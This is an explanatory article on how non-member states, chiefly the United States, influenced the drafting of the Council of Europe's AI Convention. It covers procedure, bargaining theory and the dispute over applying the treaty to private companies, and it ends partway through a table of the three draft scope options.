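# How Non-Member States Influence Regional AI Treaties

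## How do states outside a region come to negotiate its treaties?

States outside a region sometimes help to write a regional organisation's treaties. They have no vote, and they can choose whether to join a treaty once the text is final. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, has worked this way for decades. The most recent large example is its framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the AI Convention), which opened for signature on 5 September 2024 as the first binding international treaty on AI. The 46 members negotiated it with the European Union and eleven non-member states. Seven are in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru and Uruguay), and the other four are Australia, Israel, Japan and the Holy See.

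The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU states belong to both. The EU passes laws that bind its members, such as the AI Act. A Council of Europe treaty binds no state when it is adopted. According to the Council of Europe's *About Treaties*, the conventions are not acts of the organisation and have legal force only because states chose to sign and ratify them.

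Because the Council of Europe's treaties depend on consent, they can bind a non-member such as Canada as well as a member such as Croatia. Non-European states cannot become members, since the Council's founding Statute allows only European states to be invited to join. But *Treaty-Making in the Council of Europe* (Polakiewicz, 1999) already listed Australia, Canada, Israel and the United States among the parties to some of the 173 treaties then in existence.

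For AI, there was also a political motive. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) records that in September 2022 Jan Kleijssen, a senior Council official, told the negotiators that they had a rare chance to set standards with global reach, and that undemocratic states might otherwise set them.

The treaty that came out of the talks is written in general terms. Each Party (a state or organisation that the treaty binds) must keep activities across the whole life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty sets out seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. If a system may significantly affect people's human rights, they must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions, and must have somewhere to complain.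 Parties must also assess and reduce risks, consider whether some uses call for a ban, maintain independent oversight, and report on their progress within two years. All this applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each Party chooses how to address the risks, a formula that came out of one of the hardest disputes in the talks. The treaty does not cover national defence, and Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Many of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the drafters accept in the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) that existing laws may be enough.

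### From mandate to entry into force

A Council of Europe treaty begins as a proposal from a committee, a conference of ministers or the Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of national parliamentarians. Under the procedure in the Council of Europe's *Guide to procedures applicable to the daily management of acts* (2020), the Committee of Ministers, where each member government has a representative, then adds the project to the organisation's programme. An expert committee drafts the text. The ministers ask the Assembly for an opinion, adopt the treaty and open it for signature.

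Adoption makes the wording final. It requires two-thirds of the votes cast, which must also be a majority of all the representatives, according to the Council of Europe's treaty glossary. With 46 members, that means 31 votes if everyone votes, and never fewer than 24. A state then signs to express its intention to become a Party. After signing, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it is not bound to carry the treaty out until it ratifies. The AI Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members, followed by a three-month waiting period before it enters into force.

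A non-member's powers vary a great deal along this path:

| Step | Who decides | What a non-member can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Committee of Ministers | Nothing formal, since it normally has no seat |
| Drafting | Expert committee of member states | Speak and propose text, without a vote |
| Adoption | Committee of Ministers | Nothing formal |
| Signature | Each state for itself | Sign by right, if it took part in the drafting |
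| Ratification | Each state for itself | Ratify, and count towards the five |
| After entry into force | The Parties and the Committee of Ministers | As a Party, veto amendments and invitations to new states |

Drafting is therefore the only stage before signature at which a non-member state has any standing. Non-members have no vote, but under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), they receive the same documents as members and may table proposals. A proposal can go to a vote if one member sponsors it.

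Formal votes matter less than one might expect. The AI Convention came from an "ad hoc" committee, and such committees vote only on procedure. On substance, they make a unanimous recommendation or, failing that, a majority recommendation that records the dissents. The United States had no vote, but members could not vote on substance in the ordinary way either. More seriously, a US objection did not count. If all 46 members agreed and the United States did not, the recommendation would still have been unanimous under the rules.

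### The committees and the states in them

The first of the two committees that worked on the treaty, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), studied whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. According to the Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2021), it had 129 representatives, including those of 47 member states (reduced to 46 by Russia's expulsion in 2022) and six observer states. Non-member states featured in its work from early on. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, notes that one of its two reports of December 2020 contained three national case studies, on Israel, Japan and Mexico, none of which is a member state.

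The second committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the treaty itself. Hoxtell's account and the meeting dates on the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page give most of this sequence:

- **July 2019:** The Committee of Ministers names AI a priority.
- **September 2019:** CAHAI begins its mandate.
- **December 2020:** CAHAI's feasibility study makes the case for a new binding treaty.
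- **December 2021:** CAHAI produces an outline of possible elements.
- **April 2022:** CAI meets for the first time.
- **June 2022:** The Committee of Ministers tells CAI to write a binding treaty, open to non-members.
- **September 2022:** CAI discusses its chair's "zero draft" and sets up a drafting group.
- **November 2022:** EU governments authorise the European Commission to negotiate.
- **March 2024:** CAI holds its tenth meeting, the last before adoption.
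- **17 May 2024:** The Committee of Ministers adopts the treaty.
- **5 September 2024:** The treaty opens for signature in Vilnius.

The original deadline for the text was 15 November 2023, so the talks overran by about four months.

The eleven non-members entered the AI talks by two routes. Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States are observers to the Council of Europe as a whole. The Council's *Statutory Resolution No. (93)26 on observer status* (1993) allows the Committee of Ministers to grant this status to any state that accepts democracy, the rule of law and human rights and wishes to co-operate. Observer states have a standing right to send observers to expert committees that are open to all members, so these five did not have to ask for admission to the talks.

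Six of the eleven non-member states needed a decision to admit them because they had no observer status in the Council of Europe. The committee's mandate, *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), admitted Israel from the start, and Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay joined later. The Committee of Ministers decides on such admissions by two-thirds of all its representatives, or 31 of 46 governments. The committee rules call the five states with observer status "participants" and the other six "observers", while the explanatory report calls all eleven observer states. The difference hardly mattered in the negotiations, since both groups could speak but not vote, and both paid their own expenses.

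Access to the drafting sessions did matter. The official report of the September 2022 meeting records a decision to give the drafting to a group of "potential Parties". But according to *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which attended as an observer, the committee never formally agreed to this, although the minutes presented the matter as settled. In the ICC's account, the United States proposed the closed group, and Canada and the United Kingdom supported it. When the question came back in January 2023, Slovenia, Austria and other delegations wanted to draw on outside expertise. The UK and the EU then suggested keeping the decision, and the other delegations went along, which settled the question.

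Potential Parties are the EU and any government that might sign, so the eleven non-members were inside the drafting group. Civil society and industry, which had 68 representatives in the wider committee, were outside it and could send written comments on sections of the draft between meetings. In a July 2023 letter, reproduced in part in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), civil society groups objected that the drafting group excluded Council of Europe participants as well as themselves. The change clearly benefited the United States, which had no vote but now sat in the drafting group on much the same footing as France, while bodies of the Council of Europe itself were excluded.

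Non-members could also make their case outside the formal sessions. On the first day of the January 2023 meeting, the Japanese government held an event on managing AI risks, with speakers from the governments of Canada and the United States, the EU and several international organisations. The ICC reports that several delegations later cited the event in the full committee as a reason to consider carefully how the treaty would fit with other frameworks.

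### The European Union's double position

The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, and CAI's mandate let it take part in the talks without a vote, like the United States. But its member states held 27 of the 46 votes, enough for a majority recommendation in the committee. If every government votes, adoption takes 31 votes and blocking a text takes 16, so the EU's members were four votes short of adopting a text on their own but had far more than they needed to block one.

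The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) authorised the European Commission, the EU's executive, to negotiate on matters where the Union alone has the power to act. The 27 governments kept their own seats, but the decision calls on them to support the EU's negotiator. National security was contentious. In October 2022, the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) gave EU governments two options. One described national security as the sole responsibility of each state. The other would have had the EU try to exclude the subject from the treaty, in line with the AI Act. The adopted decision contains the first option's wording on state responsibility.

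Until that decision came, most of the voting members could not take an official position on the draft. At the September 2022 meeting, the EU delegation explained that this restriction applied to the Commission and every EU state, and that they could only ask questions. Non-European delegations were free to take positions, and some asked the committee to settle the overall direction first and to treat the text as a potentially global instrument instead of a European one. Hoxtell, drawing on interviews, reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had their mandate, and that serious negotiation began only in the spring of 2023. He also concludes that the Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations. Neither had a vote, but the Commission had 27 voting governments behind it, while the United States had to find sponsors one at a time.

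### Who may sign, and who needs an invitation

Non-member states that helped draft the AI Convention can sign it at any time, and no existing Party can object. Article 30 opens the convention for signature to Council of Europe members, the EU, and non-member states that "participated in its elaboration". The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists the eleven non-member states that took part.

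All other states come under Article 31, which is much stricter. A state that stayed out of the drafting, such as Brazil or India, must wait until the treaty is in force and then obtain an invitation from the Committee of Ministers. The ministers need the unanimous consent of the Parties before they decide by a two-thirds majority, which must include every Party with a seat on the Committee. The CAI web page describes the treaty as open for signature to non-members whether or not they helped to draft it, but the treaty text governs. The same page lists Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana among the CAI's observer states. They are not among the eleven states in the explanatory report, so they appear to need an invitation too.

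Ratification changes a non-member's position more than any earlier step. As a Party, the state sits in the Conference of the Parties, which oversees the treaty, and pays a share of the costs that it agrees with the Committee of Ministers. It can veto the entry of any state that needs an invitation to join. It can also propose amendments. The Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment and every Party must accept it before it takes effect, so a non-member that has ratified can block any change to a text it could not vote on. Signing alone gives a state none of these powers, and the United States, which signed on the day the treaty opened for signature, would have to ratify to gain them.

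## Why would members give ground to a state that has no vote?

Members have a reason to compromise because a treaty binds only the states that join it. If much of the AI industry is in a state outside the organisation, a strict treaty among the members will not cover that part of the industry, and a milder one that the outside state joins may achieve more. By compromising, the members trade some depth (how much the treaty requires of its parties beyond what they would have done anyway) for breadth (how much activity it covers).

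Suppose, for example, that a treaty's value is the share of AI activity it covers multiplied by its depth. The members account for 20% of activity and want a depth of 10. One outside state accounts for 50% and will accept a depth of 4 at most. All parties have to share a single text.

| What happens | Activity covered | Depth | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members keep the strict text and the outsider stays out | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
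| Members weaken the text and the outsider joins | 70% | 4 | 2.8 |
| Members weaken the text and the outsider still stays out | 20% | 4 | 0.8 |

The members have to choose before they know whether the outsider will join, because the wording becomes final at adoption and any ratification comes later. If *p* is the chance that the outsider ratifies, the weaker text is worth 2.8*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) on average, or 0.8 + 2*p*. Members gain by conceding only if this exceeds 2.0, which requires the outsider's chance of ratifying to be above 60%.

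Comparing the members' loss with their possible gain gives the same answer. Weakening the text loses them 1.2 for certain, which is their own 20% times the six points of depth they give up. If the outsider joins, they gain 2.0, which is its 50% times the depth of 4. Members therefore break even if the outsider's chance of joining is 1.2 divided by 2.0, or 60%. An outsider with only 25% of activity would bring in 1.0, so members would lose by conceding to it even if it were certain to ratify. That is why the United States could ask for more than Uruguay in the AI talks, although neither had a vote.

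### How much of the industry is outside

The real figures are more lopsided than the example. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG based on Epoch AI and Federal Reserve data, is a rougher source but includes the EU. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, counts the notable models released in 2025.

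| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | Not given |
| AI computing power, 2025–26 estimate (MUFG) | 75% | 15% | Under 5% (EU only) |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | 2 |

The two European models came from France and the United Kingdom, both members of the Council of Europe. The count includes only models that Epoch AI's staff pick by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations, and a model with authors in two countries can count twice. The staff also keep adding to the database, and the chapter's web page at Stanford HAI now gives 59 models for the United States and 35 for China.

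The American lead in computing power is still growing. A Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts the US share of newly acquired computing power at 78% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. European governments don't seem able to simply wait for the balance to change. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection, assumes that Europe will have around 5% of the total in 2031.

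The United States can bring only limited breadth because China took no part in the AI talks. China's share of computing power is also uncertain. It has about 18% by number of chips, as 何 reports, but many of those chips are less powerful. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese figures as lower bounds because it can count only verified systems. The two countries are closer in model quality than in computing power. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

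By MUFG's estimates, the Council of Europe's members have at most 10% of the world's AI computing power, counting all of the "other" category as theirs. If the members have 10% and the outsider has 75%, the loss from conceding in the example falls to 0.6 and the possible gain rises to 3.0. The break-even chance of ratification drops from 60% to 20%, so conceding could be worthwhile even if ratification were fairly unlikely.

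But this probably overstates American leverage, since computing power is only a proxy for what the AI Convention covers. The treaty's firmest duties concern public authorities. If a French welfare office uses an American model in an American data centre, France is responsible for that use under the treaty, whether or not the United States joins. The chip figures don't show how much activity is of this kind. Epoch AI cautions in *AI Chip Owners* that its data track who owns chips, and that most leading AI developers do not own the ones they use.

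### Tied hands

Members want the outsider to join because its industry is large, but they cannot tell from this how deep a treaty it would accept. The outsider has an incentive to understate its limit. A government that would accept a depth of 6 would like members to believe its limit is 4, because its threat not to sign a deeper treaty works only if they believe it.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, describes one way to make such a threat believable. Schelling argued that a negotiator who plainly cannot concede is in a strong position, because the other side can see the constraint and has to work around it. One of his examples was a US executive branch whose negotiating position the legislature has fixed by law.

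The political scientist Robert Putnam built a fuller theory on this idea in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). He describes governments as playing "two-level games". Negotiators bargain with each other on one level, and on the other each needs approval at home from a legislature, government agencies, interest groups or anyone else who can stop the deal. Each side's "win-set" is the range of deals that would get this approval. An agreement is possible only where the win-sets of all sides overlap.

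In the earlier example, if the outsider were certain to ratify, the members would gain from any shared text with a depth above about 2.9, since 70% of 2.9 is roughly the 2.0 they can get alone. If the outsider's legislature would approve anything up to 7, the bargain could end up anywhere between 2.9 and 7. A smaller win-set, with a limit of 4, shrinks that range to between 2.9 and 4, and the members lose all the outcomes they liked best. If the limit is 2, no deal is possible. A stricter legislature therefore helps its negotiators only while its limit still allows a deal the members would accept. Schelling gave the same warning about stalemate.

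American negotiators have often used this kind of argument. During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the Secretary of State told the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, the two-thirds majority the US constitution requires. In the AI talks, US officials could not promise to regulate private companies beyond what Congress had already authorised, and Hoxtell reports that they insisted the United States could sign only if companies were left out by default.

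His source for this is one government participant in the talks, and such claims deserve some suspicion. Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called complaints about domestic constraints "the natural thing to say" at the start of a tough negotiation. In this case, though, other delegations could check the claim. Congress was still debating what to do about AI, and President Biden could use only executive orders and other powers under existing law.

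Members can also be unable to give ground. The United States wanted the AI Convention to cover national security, but the European Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree to this. Hoxtell writes that the United States eventually accepted that the EU's position would not change. A threat to stay out was of little use here, because such a threat is much less believable when a treaty demands too little of a state than when it demands too much.

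### The trouble with a strict legislature

The same legislature that strengthens a negotiator's bargaining position makes the promised ratification less likely. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break a promise it could keep, from involuntary defection, in which it wants to keep the promise but cannot get approval at home. Outsiders find the two hard to tell apart, and a government that has changed its mind may well blame its legislature.

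Members risk making their concessions before the non-member delivers its own. Something similar happened at the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and President Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. Because Congress was blocking Carter's energy programme, his officials had to persuade the others that he was too constrained to promise more but could still deliver what he did promise. West Germany and Japan carried out their commitments more than six months before Carter made his decision on oil prices.

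Carter kept his word, but he was able to lift the controls by administrative decision. A president who needs the votes of 67 senators cannot keep a promise that way. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, US negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused.

The example shows how quickly this problem can erase the gains. If the outsider's limit falls from 4 to 3, the members' loss rises to 1.4 and their possible gain falls to 1.5, so they need a 93% chance of ratification to break even, instead of 60%. The concession might make ratification somewhat easier, but if the legislature was hard to satisfy at 4, ratification is unlikely to be nearly certain at 3.

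Putnam mentions one remedy, which is to demand that the other negotiator secure some domestic room to negotiate before the talks begin. The Council of Europe's procedure includes no such step, and a non-member that has signed can take as long as it likes to ratify.

### Friends with votes

A state without a vote needs members to argue its case. Hoxtell recounts that in the AI talks, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American push for breadth and flexibility. Of the three, only the United Kingdom had a vote, and one vote was far too few to block adoption.

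A single ally among the members can do more for a non-member state when a committee is seeking consensus, because the chair has to deal with each objection. When a deadline is close, it is often easier to soften a sentence than to keep arguing about it. A British objection, unlike an American one, could also cost the committee its unanimity, though this gave Britain a power to delay and embarrass more than a veto.

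Consensus also helps a non-member when the members want it to join the treaty. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the committee, argued for a binding treaty that would leave states room to fit the obligations into their own legal systems. A chair with that aim has little reason to dismiss a likely signatory's objections just because that state has no vote.

Some members may welcome the pressure. Hoxtell names eight EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, that cared more about broad participation than about an ambitious text. According to Putnam, the German chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended at Bonn to be reluctant about a stimulus he privately favoured, and "let himself be pushed". A government that would like a lighter AI treaty can do the same and let the United States take the criticism. This makes it hard to tell how much of a concession was due to the outsider, because some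 members wanted it anyway.

A non-member state can also gain influence through expertise, without making threats. When a discussion is stuck, a delegation with experienced lawyers and engineers can offer wording that seems to solve the problem. Others then tend to amend that wording instead of starting again, so its basic choices survive. Hoxtell lists both technical expertise and political leverage among the reasons for the outsized influence of the United States. The two are hard to separate, since the country with the most AI researchers also has the largest AI industry. Expertise alone is probably weaker than leverage, because members can accept an outsider's well-made definition and still reject its position on what the treaty should cover.

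### Somewhere else to go

A state that dislikes a draft can also take the subject to another organisation. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when a firm or organisation gets worse, people can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"), and that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave. But he also saw that people who can leave easily may not bother to complain.

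A non-member state loses very little by leaving negotiations at the Council of Europe, because it has no membership to give up. The United States could also have settled for the non-binding AI principles that already existed at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies where it has a full seat. Members that wanted a binding treaty with the United States in it had no obvious second venue, so they were more dependent on the outcome than the United States was.

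Erik Voeten analysed a related problem in "Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action" (2001). The permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a military operation, but the United States may be able to act without the Council. In Voeten's model, the others may therefore accept a proposal they dislike, because they would rather compromise than be bypassed. A veto gives its holder less leverage when the other side has a good alternative, and so do the votes of Council of Europe members when a non-member state has one.

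The value of the alternative depends on what the outsider wants. Hoxtell reports that the Biden administration saw a binding convention as a way to build agreement among democracies on how governments should use AI, and as a tool in its rivalry with China. Non-binding principles could not fully serve those purposes. The United States therefore had something to lose by walking away, which made its threat not to sign less attractive to carry out than its position on paper suggests.

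### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is the members' own law. In the example, members that weaken the treaty also weaken the rules on their own 20% of activity. This was largely untrue for the 27 EU states, because the AI Act was going to bind them whatever the AI Convention contained. Hoxtell found that EU officials knew that complying with the Act would satisfy their treaty obligations, and that this knowledge guided their whole approach. They accepted a more flexible text in exchange for a more global one.

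If domestic law keeps the members at a depth of 10 regardless, a weak treaty does not weaken their rules at home. The 60% threshold then falls to zero, and even a small chance that the outsider will join makes the concession worthwhile. This may explain more about the AI talks than any American threat does. It applies much less to the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, for which the treaty might have been the main source of new duties.

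The example also treats the members as one actor with one preference, but the United Kingdom, for instance, wanted much the same flexibility as the United States. It counts all AI activity equally, although a system that helps to decide asylum claims matters more for human rights than one that recommends films. It also gives every level of depth some value, but some duties lose most of their value when weakened. For example, a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who cannot find out that an AI system was involved.

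The calculation also omits factors that may make concessions more worthwhile. A large state's participation can broaden the treaty further by drawing in others. One of Hoxtell's interviewees expected that if some key states ratified, more would follow to have a say. A signature without ratification has some value too, since a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose. Members may also avoid part of the choice by letting parties take on different obligations under the same treaty.

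Finally, the chance of ratification depends partly on the text and partly on elections that may come between adoption and ratification, so negotiators can only estimate it. A member government could judge the odds sensibly in 2023 and still face a different American president in 2025.

### When the outsider's position is weak

An outsider has little leverage if the members can do well enough alone. If the shares in the example were reversed, so that members had 50% of activity and the outsider 20%, the strict text would be worth 5.0 without the outsider and the weak one only 2.8 with it. The members should then adopt the strict text and let the outsider join later.

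Going ahead without an outsider can change what the outsider wants. Lloyd Gruber called this "go-it-alone power" in *Ruling the World* (2000). When some states start an arrangement without the others, those left out may find that the status quo is gone and that joining is now better than staying out, even if they would have preferred that nobody had started. One of his cases is Mexico, which sought a trade agreement with the United States after Canada had concluded one. The effect is likely to be weaker for a human rights treaty, since a state that stays out of the AI Convention does not lose access to a market.

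Leverage should also be weak when the outsider is unlikely to join on any terms. If its chance of ratifying is 10%, the weaker text in the example is worth 1.0 on average, half of what the members could have had alone. Hoxtell considered US ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration, but wrote this in November 2025, long after the text was final. To protect themselves, members have to ask about ratification while they can still change the wording.

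The outsider's companies may also have to follow the members' rules to sell in the members' market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels Effect". *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), written before the AI Act was final, examines when the effect would extend to AI products sold outside the EU. A company that has built a compliant version for the European market may find it cheaper to sell that version everywhere than to maintain two. This is more likely if the European market is too large to abandon, if customers will keep buying despite higher costs, and if developers would have to split the two versions early in the design.

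"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" expected companies to follow EU rules outside the EU mainly for some of the systems that the draft AI Act called "high-risk", a category it put at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Medical devices and some software for managing workers were likely cases. Where companies already follow the members' rules abroad, the members get some of the protection that they would otherwise have to make concessions for, so the outsider has less to offer.

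The EU's market influence works least well for government use of AI, where the AI Convention's duties are firmest. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect less likely for various government applications, whose markets tend to be regional. European market rules may change the product an American company sells in Ohio, but they give the EU no say over how an American police force or benefits agency uses it. Members would still need the United States to join the Convention to influence that use.

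## How did the United States and its allies change what the AI Convention asks of companies?

The first draft of the AI Convention covered both companies and public authorities. The final treaty lets each state choose how to deal with companies, except those working for the state. This change took place between June 2022 and March 2024. The United States wanted the treaty to bind only public bodies unless a state chose to add its companies. The European Commission wanted it to cover companies unless a state exempted them. Hoxtell calls the American model opt-in and the Commission's model opt-out.

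Both the opt-out and opt-in models would let a government keep its companies out of the treaty, but only opt-out would cover them by default. Under opt-out, a government that wanted to exempt its companies would have to announce that it was excluding them from a human rights treaty, whereas under opt-in it could leave them out without announcing anything.

Sources differ slightly on which governments backed the United States. The news outlet Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) lists the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. Hoxtell lists Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) lists all four. Of these governments, only the United Kingdom had a vote. The official meeting reports rarely name a delegation, so the public record of who argued what depends heavily on Euractiv's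 anonymously sourced reporting and Hoxtell's interviews.

### The drafts before the American proposal

The committee's chair put forward the first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on 30 June 2022. Article 4 applied it to AI systems throughout their life, whether "public or private actors" were responsible for them. Statewatch, a civil liberties group that published the draft, wrote in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the rules covered only the public sector, but Article 4 contradicts this.

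The zero draft would have imposed substantial duties on companies. If an AI system made or substantially informed a decision that affected someone's rights, that person could have asked for a human review. States would have had to make developers and users of high-risk systems take preventive measures and keep records. States would also have had to ban certain harmful kinds of social scoring used to decide who gets essential services, with no exception for private firms. Public bodies and companies acting on their behalf would have had extra duties, such as considering whether a system was necessary before using it.

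Governments had until September 2022 to comment. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains submissions from seven member states and one observer state, Japan, but none from the United States. Japan called the scope "unclear and too broad" and doubted that many of the other provisions were feasible. Switzerland wanted the treaty to reflect the different responsibilities of public and private actors, with specific requirements for governments where appropriate. Turkey wanted broader wording because mentioning only the public and private sectors might seem to leave out NGOs.

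The British submission did not ask for the treaty to cover companies, although several others did. According to Statewatch, it consisted of "initial official-level views" written while the country was between governments. The Council of Europe's own anti-racism commission, by contrast, regretted that the stricter rules applied only to public bodies, because it considered discrimination by private firms just as common and damaging.

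The chair's next text, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), kept the phrase "public or private actors" but asked less of companies. It had one chapter for public authorities and another for goods and services in essential areas such as health, housing, employment and finance. In those areas, states had to make sure AI use complied with domestic and international law, insofar as that law already required companies to respect human rights. A state whose law required little of companies would have had little to enforce under that article. The draft dropped the list of banned practices but kept the right to human review.

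This softening came in January 2023, five months before the United States drafted treaty language for its opt-in model. The chair said the revision took account of comments from all delegations, including those without a vote. American objections may therefore have had some effect by then, but Switzerland, a member state, had also asked for a distinction between public and private actors.

### The move to a closed drafting group

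By the time the revised draft appeared, the closed group of potential Parties had taken over the drafting. Like the ICC, Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the committee had never formally agreed to this. According to Euractiv, as quoted by Statewatch, the secretariat wrote the American proposal into the minutes as if the committee had agreed to it. But the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), dated 23 September, records that the committee adopted the list, including the decision to create the group.

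Both versions may be partly true. A chair can treat silence as consent, and tired delegates can approve a list of decisions without noticing that one of them settles a question they thought was still open.

Euractiv reported in June 2023 that the United States had asked for the closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. It added that this mattered especially because the United States had been trying to narrow the treaty's scope from the first day. Euractiv's anonymous sources also said that Washington had pressured the secretariat, which wanted the United States to sign. No published document confirms the pressure. The secretariat's interest in an American signature is easier to believe, since a treaty with global ambitions needed signatories from outside Europe.

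Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), asked the committee to reconsider and give them seats in the drafting group or, failing that, permission to observe. According to the Council of Europe's report of the January 2023 meeting, four member states supported closer observation by outsiders. The chair, Thomas Schneider, replied that involving outside groups did not mean opening every discussion to them, and that they had already contributed to the preparatory work in the earlier committee, CAHAI. He proposed holding a full meeting before and after each drafting session so that outsiders could comment on the text and the reasons for each change.

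Schneider then asked the voting members whether they wanted to revise the decision, and the committee upheld it. The United States may have asked for the closed group, but it could not have kept the group closed against the members' wishes. The EU, whose states held most of the votes, had suggested keeping the decision. Hoxtell also counts the limits on outside participation among the compromises the European Commission made.

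Later that month, a group of NGOs published Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023). The NGOs were observers outside the drafting group, and they urged the committee to use CAHAI's earlier proposals as a minimum for the new text.

The arrangement became less open as the talks went on. In June 2023, the committee set up a series of informal drafting meetings for the rest of the year. Outsiders could send written comments beforehand, according to the Council of Europe's report. The fifth meeting ended on 18 January 2024, and the committee received the resulting text on Friday 19 January and began to discuss it the following Tuesday. This left an NGO with a small staff one working day to study the new wording. The drafting group's papers were also classified, so representatives could not easily ask their members for advice.

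Officials who defended the closed group told Hoxtell that it made the talks faster and more candid, and that leaked positions had complicated the negotiations. Their argument has some force, since a delegate who suggests a compromise in public may be attacked at home before anyone has accepted it. The main American demand still became public, because the United States presented its opt-in proposal to the full committee and Euractiv printed the wording within about a week. But outsiders could not see how other governments responded, including which EU states were prepared to give way.

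It is hard to know whether an open group would have produced a stronger text, because NGOs had no vote and had some success even from outside the room. Hoxtell credits them with securing the duty to assess AI systems' impact on human rights, and officials told him that the NGOs' arguments had affected negotiating positions.

Companies also lost access to the drafting, but this probably mattered less to them than to the people who wanted the treaty to cover companies. Firms such as Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part in the wider committee, but Hoxtell found that they said little because they realised early on that the treaty would probably suit them. American firms expected no new rules from it, and European firms would have to follow the AI Act anyway. Corporate attendance fell considerably after the committee released its July 2023 draft.

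### The American proposal

At the committee's meeting of 31 May to 2 June 2023, the United States proposed its opt-in clause. According to the text in Euractiv, any Party "may" declare how far the treaty applies beyond AI systems that the state designs, develops or uses, or that others handle on its behalf. A Party could do so when it signed or ratified the treaty, or at any later time. A government that never made a declaration would have had no duties under the treaty concerning companies that were not acting on its behalf.

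American officials pointed to the limits on their powers at home and told Hoxtell they did not want a treaty to go further than Congress had. They could accept rules for companies working for public agencies, because Congress had already given the executive authority in that area. President Biden's executive order on AI likewise applied largely to federal agencies.

These limits explain why the United States could not accept the zero draft, but they do not fully explain the June proposal, which did not require states to do anything about most companies. A government without an AI law can still use its existing laws on consumer protection or discrimination, and it can publish guidance. The United States could have promised that much without going back to Congress, and the final treaty requires something close to it.

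Euractiv suggested that the American wording also served to avoid embarrassment. Treaties usually let states declare what they want to leave out, whereas an opt-in would spare a government from having to exempt its companies by name. Hoxtell makes the same point about the final result. The two explanations are compatible, since domestic law limited what American officials could promise and they also had an interest in not drawing attention to that limit.

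Euractiv understood that the secretariat was willing to accept an opt-in, even one that took the treaty below the Council of Europe's usual standards, to secure broad participation. One anonymous source gave a more practical reason, though a single unnamed source is thin evidence. The source said the Council hoped Washington would pay for outreach on the AI treaty, as it was doing for the Budapest Convention on cybercrime.

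In July, the chair and secretariat produced the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its scope article applied to any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and omitted both the zero draft's phrase about public and private actors and the American opt-in. Read literally, the article still included companies, since a bank's lending software can interfere with rights as much as a tax office's software can. An asterisk marked the article as a proposal that the committee had not yet discussed. The chair probably removed the disputed words so that work on the other articles could continue.

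### Three options and a stalemate

The committee met again from 5 to 8 December 2023. Ten days later, the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft with three competing versions of the scope article.

| Option | Public authorities and those acting for them | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| A | The treaty applies | The treaty applies, with no distinction |
| B | The treaty applies | States take "appropriate steps" to realise the treaty |
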